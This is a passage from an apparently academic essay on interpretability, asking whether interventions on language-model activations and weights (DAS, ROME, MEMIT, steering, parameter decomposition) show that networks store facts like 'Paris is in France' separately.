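Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, because x₁ is 0 exactly when the new coordinates are equal. The intervention used to set one coordinate to a constant, but now it depends on the current state. The same thing happened in the circuit with D₁ and D₂, where setting B₂ meant making D₂ depend on D₁. By the theorem, the problem with that recoding is that it keeps the predictions but loses the separate vehicle.

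This suggests that an experimenter using DAS should claim to have found a subspace, but not the particular directions that span it. In a small experiment with artificial data, edits to whole blocks carried over from one trained network to four others with little error, although each network used its own coordinates inside the blocks. But the theorem takes the blocks as given. It can't be used to determine which of Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches is right, because many of them assign the same variable to entirely different neurons.

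### When the model decides what counts as an intervention

All these tests assume that everyone agrees whether an experimenter has changed only a certain variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, question this assumption with an invented dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B. She tells Omar that if he sets B to 5, A will vary as before. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now stuck at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A is unaffected, and Sofia concludes that her model was right.

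Sofia's prediction could not have failed, because by her standard Omar has intervened on B alone only if A stays the same, which is what she predicted. It would have come true even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we use the model being tested to define what counts as an intervention in this way, every model that fits the ordinary data also passes every interventional test.

It is surprisingly hard to avoid the circle, because it follows from four conditions that each look reasonable:

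1. If an action has the effects of an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
2. One action does not count as two interventions with different effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
4. An action that creates dependencies the model rules out is not an intervention.

Any rule that satisfies all four is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that have some effect. We therefore have to give something up. For instance, we could require every action to change only one variable, and reject the model if its predictions then fail.

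Their example of a model that can fail is about cholesterol. Suppose that each extra unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, while each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model that contains only total cholesterol predicts, from ordinary data, that one more unit of total cholesterol raises the score by ½. Someone then raises LDL by one unit, and the score rises by 2. This refutes the model under a non-circular rule, but under Sofia's rule its defender can say that nobody really intervened on total cholesterol.

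In a neural network, it is clear what it means to set a neuron to 2, but not which changes in activations count as setting the country. DAS picks the subspace whose swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, which comes close to the first condition. It avoids circularity because the experimenter then freezes the subspace and tests it on new swaps, where the predictions can fail. The lookup table from the theorem about unrestricted maps involves no such test.

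The same danger arises with isolation. When swapping the country also changes the language, someone who believes the network encodes them separately can say, like Sofia, that the swap intervened on more than the country. Sometimes this is true, and intervening on a better subspace will change the country without changing the language. But if they can say this every time, a low Iso score can never count against separate encoding. Jørgensen and colleagues recommend that causal theories of language models specify how an intervention may affect the model's other attributes. For RAVEL, this would mean deciding before the experiment whether changing the country should also change the language.

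### Whether several descriptions can be true at once

Many philosophers of science would see no problem with a network having several correct descriptions. A map of a city's streets doesn't conflict with a map of its underground, and Jørgensen and colleagues see no need for a single correct causal representation of a system. This reply fits some cases from neural networks. In the puzzle about pairs, DAS matched the network to both the two-pair algorithm and the one that records only whether the first pair matches, but the second algorithm just omits part of the first.

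The two algorithms for exclusive or are a harder test because neither is a less detailed version of the other. Suppose a network has a four-neuron layer that holds P, Q, R and S, and the rest of the network computes the answer from them. Could both algorithms correctly describe this layer?

On the input (1, 0), the four values are 1, 1, 1, 0. Copying P from a run on (0, 0) changes them to 0, 1, 1, 0, and the algorithm with P and Q predicts that the answer is now 0. On the input (0, 0), the values are 0, 1, 0, 0. Copying R from a run on (1, 0) also changes them to 0, 1, 1, 0, but the algorithm with R and S predicts an answer of 1. The network can give only one answer from the same four values, so a single experiment refutes at least one of the two algorithms. The choice of level makes no difference here.

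In another network, both algorithms can be right because they describe successive steps of one longer computation. The first layer holds P, Q and a copy of the first input. The second layer sets R to 1 if P, Q and the copy are all 1, and sets S to 1 if P and Q are 1 and the copy is 0. The output is 1 if either R or S is 1. Swaps of P and Q in the first layer always have the effects that the first algorithm predicts, and swaps of R and S in the second layer always have the effects that the second algorithm predicts.

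So the pluralist reply is sometimes correct, but we have to check whether each pair of descriptions ever predicts different results from the same state. Méloux and colleagues' count doesn't show how many of their explanations would pass this check.

Claiming that a network encodes one content separately does not require a unique description of the whole network. In the two-layer network, "at least one input is 1" has its own neuron in the first layer. The algorithm with R and S is consistent with this because it doesn't cover that layer. The claim is in doubt only if a rival description fits all the swaps so far but omits the content or assigns a different one to the same vehicle. An experimenter can leave the rest of the algorithm open if they have looked for such rivals and run the swaps that would tell them apart.

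## Whether changing an activation shows what the weights store

If an experimenter swaps the activation in the subspace that encodes a city's country, a language model may complete "Paris is in" with "Japan". On the next run, without the swap, it answers "France" again because the swap didn't change the weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument was about what a network stores between runs, so a successful swap doesn't answer it directly.

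Two networks could differ only in their first ten layers, with one using separate weights for each city and the other using the same weights for all cities. If both produce the same activations at layer ten on every input, swapping activations there has the same result in both, although they store the facts differently. To learn how a network stores facts, an experimenter has to change the weights or show that a change in activations amounts to a change in weights.

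Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found that copying activations and copying weights can identify different parts of a network. They gave the same input to the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and a version tuned to follow instructions, then copied either the activation or the weights of a single attention head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model. They measured how much closer this brought the base model to the tuned model's internal response to the instruction. For an instruction about capital letters, copying activations mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out neurons in early layers. The heads apparently collect and pass on what the early neurons supply. This method finds only what tuning changed, so it can't locate facts that both models already store.

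### Two items in two weights

An edit to the weights that changes one answer and no others might seem to be the missing evidence. A very small layer shows why it is weak evidence. The layer has two inputs and one output, and its weights are 1 and 1.75. It has to give 1 for the input (1, 0) and 2 for the input (0.6, 0.8), and it does, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 2. Suppose someone wants to change the first answer to 3:

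| Added to the weights | New weights | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1.75) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1.75) | 3 | 3.2 |
| (2, −1.5) | (3, 0.25) | 3 | 2 |

Adding (2, 0) changes the weights along the first input, which also changes the second answer because the inputs overlap. Adding (2, −1.5) instead doesn't change the second answer, because that change is at right angles to the second input. It changes both weights but only one item, so items that share weights can still be changed separately.

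However, the calculation of (2, −1.5) did not use the old weights. If both weights were 0 and stored nothing, the same change would still raise the first answer by 2 and leave the second unchanged. A targeted change exists for any starting weights if the inputs are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, as many as 3,072 inputs can meet this condition. Since a targeted edit is guaranteed to exist when they do, its existence is weak evidence that training stored the items separately.

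The guarantee no longer holds with a third input. The targeted edit lowers the answer to (0, 1) from 1.75 to 0.25. An edit that leaves far more answers unchanged than the layer has dimensions is more impressive. But in a layer like this one, it shows that the earlier layers give the edited item a distinctive input, not that the edited weights had stored the item separately.

### Swaps that do the work of edits

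We can make the same edit without changing the weights. We leave them at (1, 1.75) and move each input (x₁, x₂) along the first axis by 2x₁ − 1.5x₂. The input (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), which gives an output of 3, while (0.6, 0.8) does not change. Any later layer receives exactly what it would have received if we had changed the weights.

Makelov and colleagues found an approximate version of this equivalence in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They studied ROME, a method for editing facts that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME replaces an MLP's output weights, W₂, with W₂ + abᵀ. This is a *rank-one* change, because it measures the neurons' activations x along one direction, b, and adds the corresponding multiple of one vector, a, to the MLP's output. If b responds to "Eiffel Tower" and a makes "Rome" more likely, the model will put the tower in Rome. A swap along a direction d, with source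 activations x_s, has a similar effect on the output:

ROME adds (b · x) a
The swap adds (d · x_s − d · x) W₂d

An ordinary swap uses a direction d of length 1, which limits the size of its effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed d to have any length and set the source term to zero. Their intervention turns the activation x into x − (d · x)d, which has the same effect as changing the weights from W₂ to W₂ − W₂ddᵀ.

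Makelov and colleagues then looked for the d that best imitated each ROME edit. W₂ has to map one part of d to a. The other part can lie in the many dimensions that W₂ maps to zero, where it doesn't affect the output but helps d respond to the right subject. In layers 20 to 35, these interventions closely matched the edits. When they removed the part that W₂ maps to zero, the interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore work through a dormant direction, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

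They also showed the converse, that if a swap along one direction in an MLP succeeds, there is a rank-one weight edit with the same effect at that token. The edit also applies to every other token, but this had a negligible effect on the model's predictions. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact. This isn't a fault in ROME, since the purpose of editing is to change the model.

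Other work extends the comparison beyond ROME. If a layer computes Wh + b, adding a fixed vector to its output is the same as changing the constants b, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this to describe steering and weight tuning with one formula. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive a correspondence between the two for small changes, but also show its limits. Tuning an MLP's output weights changes the MLP's output but not the part of the residual stream that bypasses it, while steering after the MLP changes the sum of the two.

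### Edits that work at the wrong layer

The equivalence helps explain an earlier puzzle. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the MLP outputs from the clean run in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They also used ROME to give each fact a false answer, editing one layer at a time.

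At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the edits achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. They achieved over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, although tracing located many of the facts in only some of these layers. Facts that tracing placed at layer 6 were no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing results added the most when the edit trained the model to give the right answer to the same noisy prompts that tracing uses, but even then they explained only about 3% more of the variation.

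Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Makelov and colleagues' result provides a mechanism, since a rank-one edit needs only the kind of false direction they expect to find in many MLPs. But they tested the equivalence in GPT-2 XL, so it may not explain every edit to GPT-J. The low correlation may also result from a limitation of tracing, which intervenes on activations and so may show where information about a fact passes through the model, not which weights supply it.

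Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca, and had made the model more truthful by adding vectors to their outputs. This worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, by rewriting a rank-one weight change as an activation change. Editing the chosen heads then worked about as well as tuning the whole model, but so did many edits to 16 random heads. When they edited single heads, five of 24 picked at random were each enough on its own. Truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a single fact, but the experiment shows that even a very small edit can succeed at several unrelated places.

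### What an edit leaves behind

If an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it, the old fact may still be in the weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this on ROME and on MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers. For each method and model, they trained one mask that sets the same weights in the edited layer to zero, whichever fact was edited. The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights. On edits not used in training, the masks made the original answer more likely than the new one 68% to 82% of the time. A mask can't contain the answers to facts it was never trained on, so those answers must have survived in the model. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result from learned prompts, which recovered 80% of held-out original facts from edited models without changing the weights.

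After the edit, the two-weight layer has weights (3, 0.25), and you can't tell from them that the first answer used to be 1. In a language model, though, an edit can mask the old answer without removing it from the weights.

A stricter test is whether an edit also changes the conclusions that depend on the fact. If a model works out the currency used in Paris from the country, then moving Paris to Japan should change the answer to the yen. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small transformers on artificial facts and edited one fact at a time. Counting only the edits that changed the fact itself, Niu measured how often the answers to two-step questions changed correctly:

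| Type of network | Two-step answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| ordinary transformer | 0–3% |
| transformer that repeats the same layers | 4–30% |
| ordinary transformer with a shared memory | 71–96% |
| repeating transformer with a shared memory | 78–92% |

The shared memory is an extra component that the network reads several times during a run, so a later step can use a fact that an experimenter has rewritten there. The ordinary transformers may have memorised the two-step answers, since they did little better than chance on unfamiliar combinations. In that case, editing a fact would not be expected to change the two-step answers that depend on it. These are small networks with artificial data, but they show that a direct edit can succeed perfectly and still have almost no effect on what should follow from it.

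### Taking the weights apart

All these edits add something to the weights. Another approach looks for separate parts in the weights that training produced. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The aim is for each input to need as few parts as possible, and for the output to hardly change when the others are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. While the parts are being trained, a second procedure searches for the removals that change the output most. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that without the requirement about combinations, parts unrelated to the network's mechanisms could meet the other requirements.

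This comes close to functional discreteness for weights, since a part can be active on one input, idle on another, and removable. But a handful of inputs again proves little. The weights of the small layer split neatly:

(1, 1.75) = (1, −0.75) + (0, 2.5)

Removing (1, −0.75) changes the first answer to 0 and leaves the second at 2. Removing (0, 2.5) changes the second to 0 and leaves the first unchanged. As with targeted edits, such a split exists for any weights if the inputs are linearly independent. A convincing decomposition has to work on a much wider range of inputs.

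In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) provide the best evidence so far that a language model stores particular items separately. They studied two very common Python lines, "import numpy as", which continues with "np", and "import pandas as", which continues with "pd". In a 12-layer transformer, they found 248 parts that the model used for one or both lines. Removing the parts specific to one line stopped the model from producing that line's completion and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they decomposed the weights using only the two lines, without general text, removing any of the resulting parts made predictions on other text much worse.

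They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, so that the parts that respond to "numpy" wrote what the "pandas" parts used to write, and vice versa. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", even inside ordinary code, but still produced "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts. The swap is stronger evidence than a ROME edit because nobody had trained the parts to produce this result, and the researchers tried no other pairs. In a smaller model, decompositions from two random starting points also gave largely the same parts.

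Vigouroux and Sharkey call this an easy case because the items are short memorised sequences. A model may also have several redundant mechanisms for one task, and the method could miss some of them.

### How much of the sceptic's case survives

An advocate of the interventionist criterion can argue that if swapping a city's country in the activations has the predicted effect on many prompts, the later layers have a lasting disposition to use the country separately from the city's other attributes. But this shows only how the weights use a content once it is active. It is compatible with any way of storing which city belongs to which country, and the sceptics of 1990 already accepted that networks have lasting dispositions.

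For "numpy" and "pandas" the advocate can claim more, because those associations have their own parts in the weights. Whether this amounts to knowledge depends on what else the parts explain. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have *tacit knowledge* as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies denied that neural networks could. One of his conditions is causal systematicity, which means, roughly, that a single state must cause all the transitions that the piece of knowledge explains. Hardly anything follows from the fact that "np" comes after "import numpy as", so the experiment can't show whether these parts would meet this condition.

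The sceptic can no longer argue that items in shared weights must be inseparable, but can still doubt that "Paris is in France" has its own component in the weights. To remove that doubt, an experimenter would have to find such a component by decomposing the trained weights, not by training an edit to produce the desired answer. The experimenter would also have to show that removing or redirecting the component changes the answers about Paris that depend on its country, leaves other answers unchanged, and leaves no copy of the old fact that a mask or a prompt could recover.
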